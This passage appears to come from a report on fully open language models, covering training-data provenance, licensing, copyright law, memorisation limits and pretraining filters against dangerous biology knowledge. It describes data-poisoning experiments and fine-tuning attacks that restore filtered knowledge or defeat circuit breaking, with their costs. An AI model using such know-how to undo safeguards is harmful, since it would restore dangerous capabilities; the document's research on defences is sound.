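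The tool is fast because Ai2 prepared an index that, much like a dictionary, lists every position in the corpus sorted by the text that follows it. To find a phrase, the software looks in the middle of the list, decides which half must contain the phrase, and repeats with that half. About 42 steps narrow 4.6 trillion positions down to one. The software does this from every starting point in the answer, keeps the longest and most unusual matches, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. In a test on 98 conversations, it took 4.5 seconds on average.

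Liu and colleagues give several examples of the tool's use. When OLMo generated the claim that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, the tool found the same words in the training data, and a user could open the original web page to judge whether it was reliable. The tool also matched a phrase in a Tolkien-style story to a piece of Hobbit fan fiction.

But a match doesn't show that a document caused the answer, as Liu and colleagues warn. In another example, OLMo solved a maths competition problem, and one line of its working appeared word for word in the post-training data. That line calculates the number of ways to choose four things from ten, which is 210. Plenty of textbooks contain the same calculation, so the match doesn't show that OLMo had memorised the solution. Other methods try to estimate how much each document influenced an answer, but they take too much computing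 to run on trillions of tokens.

The tool can also miss the true source if the wording has changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a preliminary test on computer code in which the researchers changed some of the names. OLMoTrace did well on passages of seven tokens. On passages longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a rival method on a measure of how highly each tool ranked the true source. Each changed name broke the match into short fragments that appeared in many other documents.

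OLMoTrace can therefore help users check one answer or researchers look for memorised text, but it can't show whether the next answer will be safe. Even if every document in a corpus were harmless, a model could still combine what it had learned into something dangerous.

### Finding out when a behaviour forms

Researchers can compare a model's published checkpoints to see when a behaviour appeared, or resume training from one to try something different. Souly and colleagues resumed training EleutherAI's Pythia from a checkpoint halfway through its training to test various mixtures of clean and poisoned text. This took much less compute than pretraining a new model for each mixture.

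For Apertus 1.5, the team published a model from each stage of post-training. Comparing them can show which stage caused a problem. On RULER, a test of finding and combining information in long texts, the 8B base model scored 61.5% with inputs of 128,000 tokens. After the first round of supervised fine-tuning, which used shorter examples, its score fell to 18.9%. A further round with long examples raised it to 59.5%. Someone with only the final model wouldn't know about the drop.

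The team also launched Apertus Claritas, a public website that collects studies of what happens inside the models, including those that found nothing. In one study, researchers tried to build a probe, a simple detector that reads a model's internal activity, to tell when the 8B model was making something up. The same method had worked on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B but failed on Apertus. They found that the numbers passing through Apertus grew about a hundredfold towards its later layers. After they corrected for this, the probe could tell a made-up answer from a sound one about 90% of the time when given one of each. The finding prompted the developers to reconsider part of their training method.

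Another Claritas study found that a probe could detect when the model was about to get stuck repeating itself. A third found that the model relies on related, more widely used languages when it translates into less common ones. When researchers suppressed the part of the model associated with the larger language, translation into Galician and Afrikaans got worse. Suppressing the part associated with the smaller language had almost no effect on translation into the larger one.

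These results are useful, but as Xu and colleagues describe them, they depend on access to the weights, not the training data. Researchers could do similar work on any open-weight model, as the comparison with Llama shows. Xu and colleagues also say that checkpoints let people study when an unsafe behaviour forms, but none of the three findings they highlight is about that.

### A fault that the documentation didn't explain

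Apertus 1.5 sometimes claims that another AI provider made it, especially in less widely used languages. Apertus 1.0 didn't do this. The developers had the complete training data and every checkpoint, so they were well placed to find out why.

Xu and colleagues checked the post-training data carefully and found nothing that gave the model another provider's identity. The data mentions Apertus, but it contains no examples written to teach the model who made it. They now suspect that the cause is text written by other models. This text could have come from web pages in the pretraining data and from worked-out reasoning that other developers had released and the Apertus team used in post-training. They cite research in which a model trained on another model's writing adopted that model's identity, even after the researchers had removed every sign of it.

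A wrong name is a minor fault, but a model might pick up a bias or a harmful habit in the same way. Zingg and colleagues point out that developers of fully open models often train on text generated by models that aren't fully open. They can publish all of that text without knowing what else their model will learn from it.

Openness at least makes the suspicion testable. Researchers could ask the published model from each stage who made it, to find when the confusion began. They could then fine-tune two copies of the base model, one on the full set of examples and one without the borrowed reasoning. If only the first copy named the wrong maker, the borrowed reasoning would be the likely cause. If both did, researchers would suspect the web text instead, which would take far more computing to test. Anyone with enough computing time could try the fine-tuning experiment on Apertus, because the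 team has published both the base model and the fine-tuning data.

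## Whether openly licensed data is enough to train a capable model

Developers can safely publish a training corpus only if they have the right to share everything in it. One way to get that right is to use only text whose owners have already given everyone permission. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on such text, and it roughly matched 2023 models trained on unrestricted text. But they found far too little openly licensed text to train a current model in the usual way. Respecting websites' opt-outs removes much less text than using only openly licensed sources, and has so far reduced performance much less.

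### Four standards for using text

Text is publicly reachable if anyone can open the page without paying or logging in. Most of it is under copyright, including nearly every blog and free news article. A stricter standard excludes websites whose owners tell AI crawlers to stay away, usually through a file called robots.txt. Websites without such an opt-out are still included, so posts by a blogger who has never heard of robots.txt stay in the corpus.

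Open licensing reverses that default. Kandpal and colleagues follow the Open Knowledge Foundation's definition, which requires the owner to have explicitly allowed anyone to use, change and share the work for any purpose. They also accept works in the public domain, such as documents by US federal employees and old books. Licences that forbid commercial use or adaptation don't qualify. Finally, a developer can sign a contract with a publisher and pay for its text.

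These standards are hard to rank. A contract is the clearest evidence that an owner agreed to AI training, but publishers who sell their text seldom want the developer to give it away, so a model trained on it usually can't be fully open. An open licence lets the developer publish the text, but someone who chose one in 2010 probably wasn't thinking about language models.

The same text can also meet one standard and fail another. People post on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, under an open licence, and their posts made up 13% of the tokens for one of Kandpal's models. But *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) treats Stack Exchange as having opted out, because the company that hosts the posts refused permission. A developer has to decide whether to follow the writers' licence or the company's refusal.

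### The main open corpora

The Common Pile draws on 30 sources, including research papers, court decisions, parliamentary debates, patents, Wikipedia and open-source code. It comes to 7.6 terabytes, but nearly two thirds of that is computer code, much of it repetitive or poor. After the team filtered out bad code, scanning errors, duplicates and text in languages other than English, 1.8 terabytes remained, more than a third of it patents.

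Much of the work went into checking licences. Lawyers use the term "licence laundering" for uploading a work one doesn't own and attaching an open licence to it. Because of this risk, Kandpal and colleagues left out several popular collections whose labels they didn't trust. They picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand and transcribed about 1.1 million videos. To find ordinary web pages, they searched 52 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for Creative Commons notices. A notice might cover only one photograph on the page, so they then checked the 1,000 largest sites themselves. After filtering, these web pages came to only 58 gigabytes, about 3% of the final text.

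Common Corpus, from the French company Pleias, is larger, at about 2 trillion tokens, and covers many more languages. Kandpal and colleagues criticise it for not keeping a licence record for every document and for using OpenAlex, a catalogue of research papers known to give wrong licences. Common Corpus competes with their own dataset, but the criticism is easy to check and matters to anyone relying on the licences.

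Institutional Books, a dataset that Harvard's library released in 2025, contains 983,004 volumes that the library identified as public domain, out of about a million scanned by Google. Because the books are old, their legal status is fairly secure, but they are a poor source on anything recent.

The KL3M corpus is even stricter. Its makers reject share-alike licences, which require anyone who adapts a work to release the result on the same terms. It is unclear whether a trained model counts as an adaptation. Excluding share-alike text removes Wikipedia and leaves a corpus made up almost entirely of government documents.

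The Dutch project GPT-NL uses data obtained under contract as well as open data. The research organisation TNO set it up with the Netherlands Forensic Institute and SURF, the computing cooperative of Dutch universities. In 2025 the project agreed with Dutch news publishers to use their archives in return for a share of the model's revenue. This gives publishers a reason to help and gives the project Dutch text it couldn't get under an open licence. Because the project pays publishers from revenue, it can't easily offer the model for free.

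All of these are much smaller than what a developer can collect from the open web. FineWeb, Hugging Face's filtered set of web pages, had about 15 trillion tokens when it came out in 2024.

| Corpus | Standard | Approximate tokens | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | Publicly reachable | 15 trillion | English web pages |
| Apertus 1.0 training text | Opt-outs respected | 15 trillion | Web pages, code and other text in over 1,000 languages |
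| Common Corpus | Openly licensed | 2 trillion | Books, newspapers, code, science and government text in many languages |
| Common Pile, after filtering | Openly licensed | 460 billion | Mostly English science, code, patents and reference text |
| Institutional Books | Public domain | 242 billion | Old library books in over 250 languages |

### What Apertus leaves out

Common Crawl respects a website's opt-out when it visits, but keeps pages from earlier visits. If a newspaper blocked AI crawlers in 2024, its articles from 2015 may still be in the archive. Apertus's developers apply opt-outs retroactively, so they remove the older pages too. Fan and colleagues, three of whom lead the Apertus project, did the same to FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of FineWeb. Applying the opt-outs in force in January 2025 removed 8% of the tokens.

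An opt-out applies to a web address, though, so it doesn't cover copies of an article on other sites. In the original data, 0.354% of documents shared a run of 50 tokens with a page from the New York Times website. After the team removed every site that had opted out, 0.267% still did. The filter removed only about a quarter of these matches, mainly because other websites had republished the articles.

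Opt-outs are harder to check for images. Xu and colleagues considered accepting images only from websites whose robots.txt settings they had on record, but this would have removed about 96% of the images in one large collection. They instead removed only images from sites known to have opted out, which were about 2% of that collection. They couldn't check opt-outs at all for some collections, which record only where each image file is stored and not the page it appeared on.

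Developers also can't remove what a trained model has learned from a website when that website opts out. Apertus 1.5 started from the weights of Apertus 1.0, so if a website opted out between the two versions, the developers could leave it out of the new training text, but Apertus 1.5 still inherited whatever the older model had learned from it.

The Apertus team is stricter about licences than the Common Pile team in one way, because it excludes datasets with share-alike terms as well as those limited to non-commercial use or research. But about two thirds of the text-only data in the early stages of Apertus 1.5's training came from two collections of ordinary web pages. A collection may carry an open licence, but as Kandpal and colleagues point out, that licence doesn't cover the documents inside it, which still belong to whoever wrote them. So although Apertus respects opt-outs, it is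 not a model trained on openly licensed text.

The developers also remove personal information, usually by searching for text patterns and replacing the matches with placeholders. The Common Pile team did this for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. The method misses personal information that follows no set pattern, such as a forum post that names a neighbour and describes her illness.

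### The Goldfish objective

A model that has read a copyrighted article lawfully can still cause trouble by reproducing it word for word. To make this less likely, Apertus's developers changed what the model learns from each passage. Ordinary pretraining lowers the average of −log *p*(next token) over the whole text. The Goldfish objective, which Abhimanyu Hans and colleagues introduced in 2024, leaves some tokens out of that average:

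L = −(1 / Σ *g*ᵢ) × Σ *g*ᵢ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *x*ᵢ is the token at position *i*, and *g*ᵢ is 0 if the objective skips that token and 1 otherwise. On average, the objective skips one token in every *k*.

If each word in "The old lighthouse keeper counted ships until the fog came" is one token and *k* is 5, the Goldfish loss might skip "keeper" and "fog". The model still reads both words and uses them to predict what follows, but training never corrects its guess at either of them. If it gives each of the other eight words a probability of 0.5 and these two a probability of 0.01, the ordinary loss is about 1.48 and the Goldfish loss about 0.69. Learning "keeper" and "fog" would be the quickest way to lower the ordinary loss, but it would not lower the Goldfish loss. When the model later tries to recite the sentence, it has to guess the word after "lighthouse", and if it writes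 "lamp", its output no longer matches the original.

The software decides whether to skip each token by a fixed calculation on the tokens just before it, so the skips look random but are the same every time a passage appears. If it chose at random each time, a model that saw a passage twice would almost certainly learn every token in it.

Hans and colleagues tested the method under extreme conditions, training a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 passes over 100 Wikipedia articles. The model could reproduce 84 of the articles exactly after ordinary training, but none after training with Goldfish at *k* = 4. Apertus uses a much milder setting that skips about one token in 50. Hernández-Cano and colleagues planted passages from old books in the training data, some of them as many as 128 times, and found that the models' continuations were hardly closer to the originals than for passages that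 weren't in the data. Xu and colleagues kept the setting for Apertus 1.5 and extended it to images and sound.

Skipping one token in 50 protects long passages better than short ones. A 500-token passage has about ten skipped tokens. If the model had an even chance of guessing each one, it would reproduce the whole passage about once in a thousand attempts. A 50-token passage, such as a verse of a song, has about one skipped token, so the model would reproduce it about half the time.

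Slightly altered copies also weaken the method. If one website changes a word in an article, the software will skip different tokens for a while after the change, and the model can learn from one copy what it missed in the other. News articles are often republished with small edits, which also limits opt-outs. The method also doesn't stop a model from learning a text's facts or imitating its style, which some authors object to just as much.

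### What it costs to respect opt-outs

Fan and colleagues measured how much performance models lose when their training data excludes sites that have opted out. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, one using the full FineWeb-Edu data and another using a version without those sites. Across ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on the full data averaged 42.5% and the one trained on the restricted data averaged 42.8%. They concluded that respecting opt-outs caused almost no loss in performance.

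The averages support "almost nothing", but not a more precise claim. The restricted model's lead comes entirely from one test, Winogrande, on which it scored 57.5% against the full-data model's 52.2%. On the other nine tests, the restricted model averaged 41.1% and the full-data model 41.4%. Both models scored about 20% on a test with five possible answers, the same as guessing. Models this small are too weak for some of the tests to reveal a difference.

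Both models were also trained on the same number of tokens, so the experiment tests whether the excluded websites had unusually valuable text. It doesn't test the effect of running out of text. Losing 8% would be a separate disadvantage for a developer who needs all the text they can find.

The team then also removed 1,158 news publishers to simulate the whole industry opting out. The average was still 42.6%. Performance didn't fall even on questions about current affairs, which the team attributed to other websites republishing the news.

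Medicine was different, because pages from major medical sites that had opted out improved scores slightly. The team took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of restricted text and continued training it on another 100 billion, with or without those pages. Adding them raised its score on one test of biomedical research from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on a set of health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%. A public health service choosing a model might care more about these small gains than about a general average. The restricted model in the first experiment was also worse at using facts from tables and lists and at rejecting claims altered to mislead it.

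In return, the model memorised less. The team gave each model the opening of New York Times articles and measured the longest stretch it reproduced exactly, which fell from an average of 23.1 to 21.3. The model also answered slightly fewer questions about the articles' contents (27.5% instead of 28.9%). Both changes are small for such a contentious source, and Goldfish probably prevents more copying than the opt-outs do.

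### What it costs to use only open licences

To test the Common Pile, Kandpal and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter Comma models, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. They compared each with models of the same size trained on as many tokens of unrestricted text. The left-hand scores below are averages over eleven tests, and the right-hand scores leave out the two programming tests.

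| Model | Tokens | All tests | Without programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma 1T | 1 trillion | 54.7 | 58.9 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | 1 trillion | 54.5 | 59.8 |
| MPT 7B | 1 trillion | 54.3 | 59.7 |
| Llama 7B | 1 trillion | 53.4 | 59.9 |
| Comma 2T | 2 trillion | 57.4 | 60.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 55.8 | 62.1 |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 2 trillion | 58.8 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 71.3 | 69.1 |

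Across all the tests, Comma scored higher than the rivals shown with the same training budget, except DeepSeek's model, but only because Comma did well on programming. Without the programming tests, it falls about a point behind the rivals shown at 1 trillion tokens and about a point and a half behind Llama 2 and DeepSeek's model. Its worst result was on HellaSwag, a test of predicting how everyday situations are likely to continue, where the smaller Comma scored 62.6% and the original Llama 76.2%. Success on that test depends heavily on blogs, how-to guides and writing about hobbies and sport, which people rarely publish under an open licence.

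The comparison may also be too kind to open data. The rival models are older, and the Comma team could use newer methods for filtering text and finishing training. A cleaner experiment in the same paper changes only the data. The team trained identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each of several corpora and averaged seven tests:

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
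| KL3M | 36.2 |
| Common Corpus | 37.6 |
| The Pile | 39.6 |
| Common Pile, filtered | 40.8 |
| FineWeb | 43.7 |

A model trained on the Common Pile scored higher than models trained on the other openly licensed corpora, and even higher than one trained on the original Pile, which included pirated books. A model trained on FineWeb beat the Common Pile model by 2.9 points, with most of the gap coming from tests of everyday common sense. The two scored about the same on school science and general academic knowledge. Programming tests would have helped the Common Pile, but none were included. Common Corpus was also at a disadvantage because it has less English and every test was in English.

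Small models trained on openly licensed data therefore seem to score around three points lower than those trained on good web data, with the loss concentrated in everyday knowledge. That is a larger loss than any Fan and colleagues found for opt-outs, though the models and tests weren't the same. It would probably matter for a general assistant, but might not for a tool that summarises research papers.

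### Whether there is enough open text

Comma 2T performs far worse than Qwen3 8B, a similar-sized model from Alibaba that trained on 18 times as many tokens. Kandpal and colleagues say this difference in training makes the comparison unfair. But closing the gap in training data would take more text than the Common Pile contains.

The team's training mixture used about 4 gigabytes per billion tokens, so the filtered corpus has about 460 billion tokens. The team repeated the best sources six times to reach 1 trillion tokens, and some as many as 16 times to reach 2 trillion. The longer run still improved the average score by 2.7 points. But a model would need about 33 passes through the whole corpus to match the 15 trillion tokens used to train Apertus 1.0, and 78 to match Qwen3. Earlier research suggests that repetition helps less at that level.

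New openly licensed text appears too slowly to make up the shortage. About half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later, which suggests that the stock of openly licensed text took roughly five years to double. At that rate, it would take another 25 years to grow from 460 billion tokens to 15 trillion.

Combining corpora would help much sooner. The Common Pile, Common Corpus and Institutional Books together have at most 2.7 trillion tokens, depending on how much they overlap. Six passes through 2.7 trillion tokens would exceed 15 trillion. The result would not necessarily be as good as training on 15 trillion tokens of fresh web text, because much of the combined text is old, badly scanned or in need of the kind of filtering that removed three quarters of the Common Pile. But a public funder could pay for better scanning and for more libraries to release their collections, which would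 benefit every later developer.

Much of the recent progress in reasoning and programming comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which depends more on computing time and good problems than on copyrighted prose. Open text might therefore only have to produce a decent starting model. The Comma experiments don't test this because they stop at the base model.

### Code, recent facts and small languages

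Openly licensed data works best for code, which programmers have long shared under licences that allow reuse. On one programming test, Comma 1T solved 36.5% of the problems when it had ten tries at each, while the best other model with the same training budget solved 27.6%. Qwen3 solved 94.5%, so the advantage holds among small, lightly trained models but is little evidence that Comma 1T's approach can compete with a modern model.

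Recent facts are harder to get from openly licensed data. After filtering, the Common Pile has about 0.3 gigabytes of news, less than 0.02 per cent of its text, from some 20 outlets that use open licences. The models in Fan and colleagues' experiment did just as well without 1,158 news publishers, but they could still learn the news from unlicensed copies on other websites, which an openly licensed corpus also excludes. Developers can partly get round this by letting the finished model search the web for recent news.

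The shortage is much worse for small languages. The Common Pile's filters remove nearly everything that isn't English. Even a project that uses ordinary web text has trouble finding enough. Prelude covers every official and co-official language of the EU, but only about 20% of its text is in languages other than English, according to OpenEuroLLM. Split evenly, that would be about 57 billion tokens for each of the other 35 languages, and the smallest will have had far less.

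Norway's Mímir project tested how much copyrighted work matters when training a model in Norwegian. The National Library of Norway, which holds copies of nearly everything published in the country, worked with Norwegian universities to train language models with and without material that publishers control. Books and newspapers tended to improve the models' Norwegian. Fiction, taken separately, seemed to lower their test scores, though tests of knowledge and language skills may not measure what a model learns from novels.

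The Norwegian result differs from Fan's for news, and the size of the language may well explain it. Thousands of websites repeat what an English newspaper reports, but few repeat what a Norwegian one does, so the Norwegian paper's archive is much harder to replace. The case for paying publishers, as GPT-NL does, is therefore stronger in Dutch or Norwegian than in English. The Mímir team hoped its findings would help the government design a scheme to compensate authors.

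### Text that other models wrote

Developers who lack enough text can generate more with a model. Kandpal and colleagues chose not to, because nobody has established whether a person can openly license the output of a model trained on unlicensed work. If the model has memorised a page of a copyrighted novel and reproduces it in a synthetic story, the person who publishes the story can't license that page because they don't own the copyright.

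Even their own corpus depends partly on a less open model, because they used Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, to transcribe the YouTube videos. A transcript mostly repeats what the speaker said, so the risk is much lower than with generated text, but a strict rule against using less open models would exclude these transcripts.

Apertus's developers accept more, including text that models have translated or rewritten. In the final main stage of Apertus 1.5's pretraining, 5.9% of the text-only data came from FineTranslations, a set of web pages that a Google model had translated into English. Another 7.2% came from an Nvidia collection that mixes web pages with text that models had rewritten. Xu and colleagues require each source to be public, to pass a licence review, and to improve results in a small trial. The data is therefore open in the sense that anyone can download and search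 it, but it doesn't show what the Google model was trained on.

Excluding all such text would limit the data available for small languages, where translation is one of the few ways to get more. A developer could reduce the problem by generating text only with models trained on openly licensed data, but those models are weaker and would produce worse text.

### What the law allows

EU copyright law has two exceptions for text and data mining, which means copying works to analyse them by computer. One lets research organisations and cultural institutions copy anything they can lawfully access for scientific research, and owners can't opt out. The other lets anyone copy for any purpose unless the owner has reserved the right, and for online material that reservation must be machine-readable. This exception is the legal basis for opt-outs such as robots.txt.

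A university could argue that the research exception lets it use more text than Apertus does. In 2024 a court in Hamburg applied that exception to LAION, a German non-profit that had collected links to images, even though companies later used the collection. It is less clear that the exception covers a model that anyone may use in a commercial product, so respecting opt-outs is safer.

The AI Act requires even open-source developers to have a copyright policy that covers opt-outs. The European Commission's template for the public summary of training data covers the main datasets and the largest websites by volume, but does not require a list of individual works. A novelist could learn from the summary that a company had crawled a certain site, but not whether her book was on it. With a fully open corpus, she could search for the book.

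Neither EU exception clearly settles what happens if a model memorises its training text. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case about song lyrics, holding that lyrics the model could reproduce were copies stored in its weights and that the mining exception didn't cover them. If other courts agree, methods that reduce memorisation, such as Goldfish, will help protect developers legally as well as being a courtesy to copyright holders.

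In the United States, most cases depend on whether training is fair use, a flexible defence based on the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market. In June 2025, a federal judge in California ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on books was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated ones was not. That September, Anthropic agreed to settle for 1.5 billion dollars, about 3,000 dollars a book. Two days after the *Bartz* ruling, another judge in the same court decided *Kadrey v. Meta* in Meta's favour. But he said that the authors had made the wrong arguments, and that training would often be unlawful if it flooded the market with competing works. Earlier that year, a court in Delaware had rejected a fair use defence from Ross Intelligence, which had used a rival's legal summaries to build a competing search tool.

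In the Anthropic case, how the company obtained the books mattered more than how it used them. A public developer that avoids pirated collections removes one of the largest known risks, even if it trains on other copyrighted text. But Zingg and colleagues still describe the legal position as unclear. Openly licensed text is the only kind a developer can train on today without much risk from future court rulings.

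### Why publishing data is riskier than training on it

The mining exceptions allow people to copy works for analysis but not to publish the copies. A developer could therefore train lawfully on web pages and still infringe copyright by posting them for others to download. Open licences permit both copying and publishing, which is a strong reason for a fully open project to prefer them.

Publishing training data also makes a developer easier to sue, since anyone can search it for evidence. Zingg and colleagues add that the risk grows if an influential body such as a government adopts the model, because more people will then examine the data. Users could lose access to the model or face legal claims themselves. Developers who are most open about their data therefore take on the most risk, and some respond by training on less data or publishing most but not all of it.

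In 2022, 79.3% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, went to models whose developers had disclosed available training data. By 2025 the share had fallen to 39%, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025). Developers' fear of legal trouble is only one possible cause. Over the same years, people moved from small tools for classifying text to chatbots and image generators, whose makers also had commercial reasons to keep their data secret.

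Published data can also disappear. RedPajama, an open imitation of the training data for Meta's first Llama model, lost its books after complaints that they included a pirated collection. The licence also changed for Finnish news archives that developers of Finnish models had used. The models still worked in both cases, but anyone who had only a list of links, the weaker form of release that Zingg and colleagues warn about, might no longer be able to rebuild the corpus. A fully open model can therefore become only partly open within a few years of release, even if its developer changes nothing.

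Open licences offer some protection here too. Creative Commons licences are irrevocable, so an owner can stop offering a work on those terms, but people who already have a copy can go on using and sharing it. This protection applies only if the person who granted the licence owned the work, which is why the Common Pile team spent so much effort guarding against licence laundering, where someone puts an open licence on a work they don't own. Someone must also have kept a copy of the work and a record of the licence it carried when they downloaded it.

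A public institution could keep a complete copy of text that has no open licence and let outsiders inspect it but not take it away. The EU's research exception allows research organisations to store copies securely so that others can verify their results. A university that did this and published a digital fingerprint of the corpus could still show auditors what its model was trained on after the original pages disappeared.

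## Whether careful choice of training data makes an open model safer

Developers of public models choose training data largely with copyright in mind, but they can also choose it for safety. They can leave out text that would teach a model something dangerous, or add text in which AI systems behave well. Leaving text out has worked fairly well at keeping dangerous knowledge out of small models. Adding text can improve how a model behaves, but a little further training may undo the improvement.

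Careful choice of training data matters most for models that anyone can download, because an attacker can train away a model's refusals but has to teach it anything it never learned. Zingg and colleagues warn that "unlearning", which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model, isn't robust. One explanation is that fine-tuning usually changes behaviour only superficially and leaves the old abilities intact, so a little more fine-tuning brings them back.

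### Filtering out dangerous biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of differently filtered text. They wanted the model to know as little as possible about biology that could help someone make a weapon. For safety, they worked with fairly harmless knowledge from the same fields.

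The filter had two steps. First, a program searched every document for 6,178 technical terms, which another language model had picked out of research papers on the subject. More than 90% of documents passed this check and went straight into the training data. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, then screened the rest. The two steps added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and discarded every document the word list flagged, which was 8.4% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in the final stage.

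The team measured dangerous knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP, a test the Apertus team also used. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%. The team removed nearly a third of the questions because three other models all answered them correctly from the answer options alone. It also made a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. Guessing would score about 25% on either version.

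| Filter | Dangerous biology, multiple choice | Dangerous biology, harder version | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list, with classifier in the final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Word list and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

The filtered models did about as well as random guessing on the harder version. Filtering barely reduced their general ability. The apparent gains in the last two rows come mostly from one test, which asks for the last word of a passage, so they probably aren't evidence that filtering made the models more capable.

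The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology papers the filter was meant to remove. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, had usually failed within a few hundred steps of such training. The filtered models resisted substantially for all 10,000 steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles didn't bring the knowledge back, although it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's processing of harmful subjects.

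Still, 10,000 steps isn't very many. Each attack took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost 136 dollars if each processor rents for 4 dollars an hour. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good data would be harder to get than computing time, since WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than 200,000 dollars to make. But some of that money must have gone on writing test questions, and the papers they used for the attack came from PubMed, a public database. Instructions for a real weapon may be much harder to collect than research papers, but nobody has measured how much harder.

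The filter also failed when the information was in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the relevant abstract came before the question. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no defence withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. O'Brien and colleagues note that people who can search for such a passage could read it themselves, so the model may not help them much. That argument is good for a single fact but weaker for someone who needs a model to explain and combine dozens of papers.

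### How quickly the knowledge comes back

Later work has tried to make filters more precise and their effects last longer. Removing a whole document is crude if only one paragraph is dangerous, so Rathi and Radford (2026) filter individual tokens in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that they trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering weakened the unwanted ability more in larger models.

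In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed text from the training data and also trained models against it. They used ordinary medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed the most medical fifth of an educational web corpus. After every 50 normal training steps, they took one step on some of the removed documents that adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting medical text. Jaggi is also one of the leads of Apertus.

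They then measured how much medical text an attacker would need to make each model as good at predicting medical papers as an unfiltered one. For the largest model, with about a billion parameters, the attacker needed only 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, to undo filtering alone, and 2.1 million to undo filtering combined with the backward steps. The combined method became more durable as the models grew, but filtering alone did not. The backward steps did little harm to general ability, though they made the model somewhat worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine.

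Even 2.1 million tokens is far fewer than the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting once a model could predict medical papers well, and a model may do that by picking up their vocabulary and style before it has learned many facts. *Deep Ignorance* tested models with questions about the facts. The smaller studies are therefore more useful for comparing methods than for predicting how long an attacker would need with a real model.

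*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that removing information from a model doesn't by itself guarantee that the model will be hard to retrain. Developers have to test resistance directly.

Some developers of biological models already rely on filtering. Evo 2, a DNA model, was trained without genomes from viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* notes that other researchers later improved some of Evo 2's risky abilities by fine-tuning it on the missing genomes. But nobody trained an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so it is hard to say how much protection the filter gave.

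Companies that keep their weights private have other options. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) puts a marker in front of hazardous sentences during training, and the company controls the marker. That wouldn't work for an open model, because anyone who downloaded it would control the marker too. Anthropic has studied a way to confine risky knowledge to parts of a model that its operator can switch off. A public developer could perhaps delete those parts before release, but it would have to show that the knowledge hadn't spread to the rest of the model.

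### What a filter misses and what it throws away

Even a good filter makes many mistakes when hazardous text is rare. Suppose a corpus has 10 billion documents and one in 10,000, or one million in total, is hazardous. A filter that catches 95% of these and wrongly removes 1% of the harmless documents would miss 50,000 hazardous documents and discard about 100 million harmless ones. Fewer than one in a hundred of the documents it removed would be hazardous.

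A second check can recover most of the harmless documents that the first check removed. If it restores 90% of them, but also 2% of the hazardous documents the first check caught, the filter wrongly discards only 10 million documents and leaves 69,000 hazardous ones in the data, 19,000 of which the second check restored. Whether the second check is worth using depends on what those 19,000 documents contain.

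The number of hazardous documents that get through a filter isn't a very good measure of danger. If 20 web pages describe the same procedure in different words, and the filter has an independent 5% chance of missing each, at least one will get through about 64% of the time. One page among 10 billion may be too little for a model to learn the procedure from. But a filter that catches 99% of hazardous documents could miss the few that explain the hardest step. A filter that sorts by subject is also unlikely to catch poisoned text disguised as harmless.

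The word list in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the relevant documents in a test set with many biology papers, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. The share of false alarms would be far higher in ordinary web text, where dangerous biology is much rarer. The random sample of 100 terms that O'Brien and colleagues published from the list includes "coronaviruses", "microcephaly" and "inactivated vaccines", and two such terms were enough to flag a document. Average scores on general tests can hide a loss of knowledge about vaccines.

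Filtering is also harder when the training data covers many languages. O'Brien and colleagues used English terms to filter English web text. The Apertus models were trained on text in more than a thousand languages, and an English word list would miss most hazardous text in Serbian or Hindi. A developer could translate the list, but would also need labelled examples in each language to train and check the classifier.

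The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says filtering training data is effective against some unwanted capabilities, but warns of high costs, errors and lower data quality. In *Deep Ignorance*, the computing needed for filtering cost little. Paying experts to label enough examples in hundreds of languages could cost much more.

### Adding examples of good behaviour

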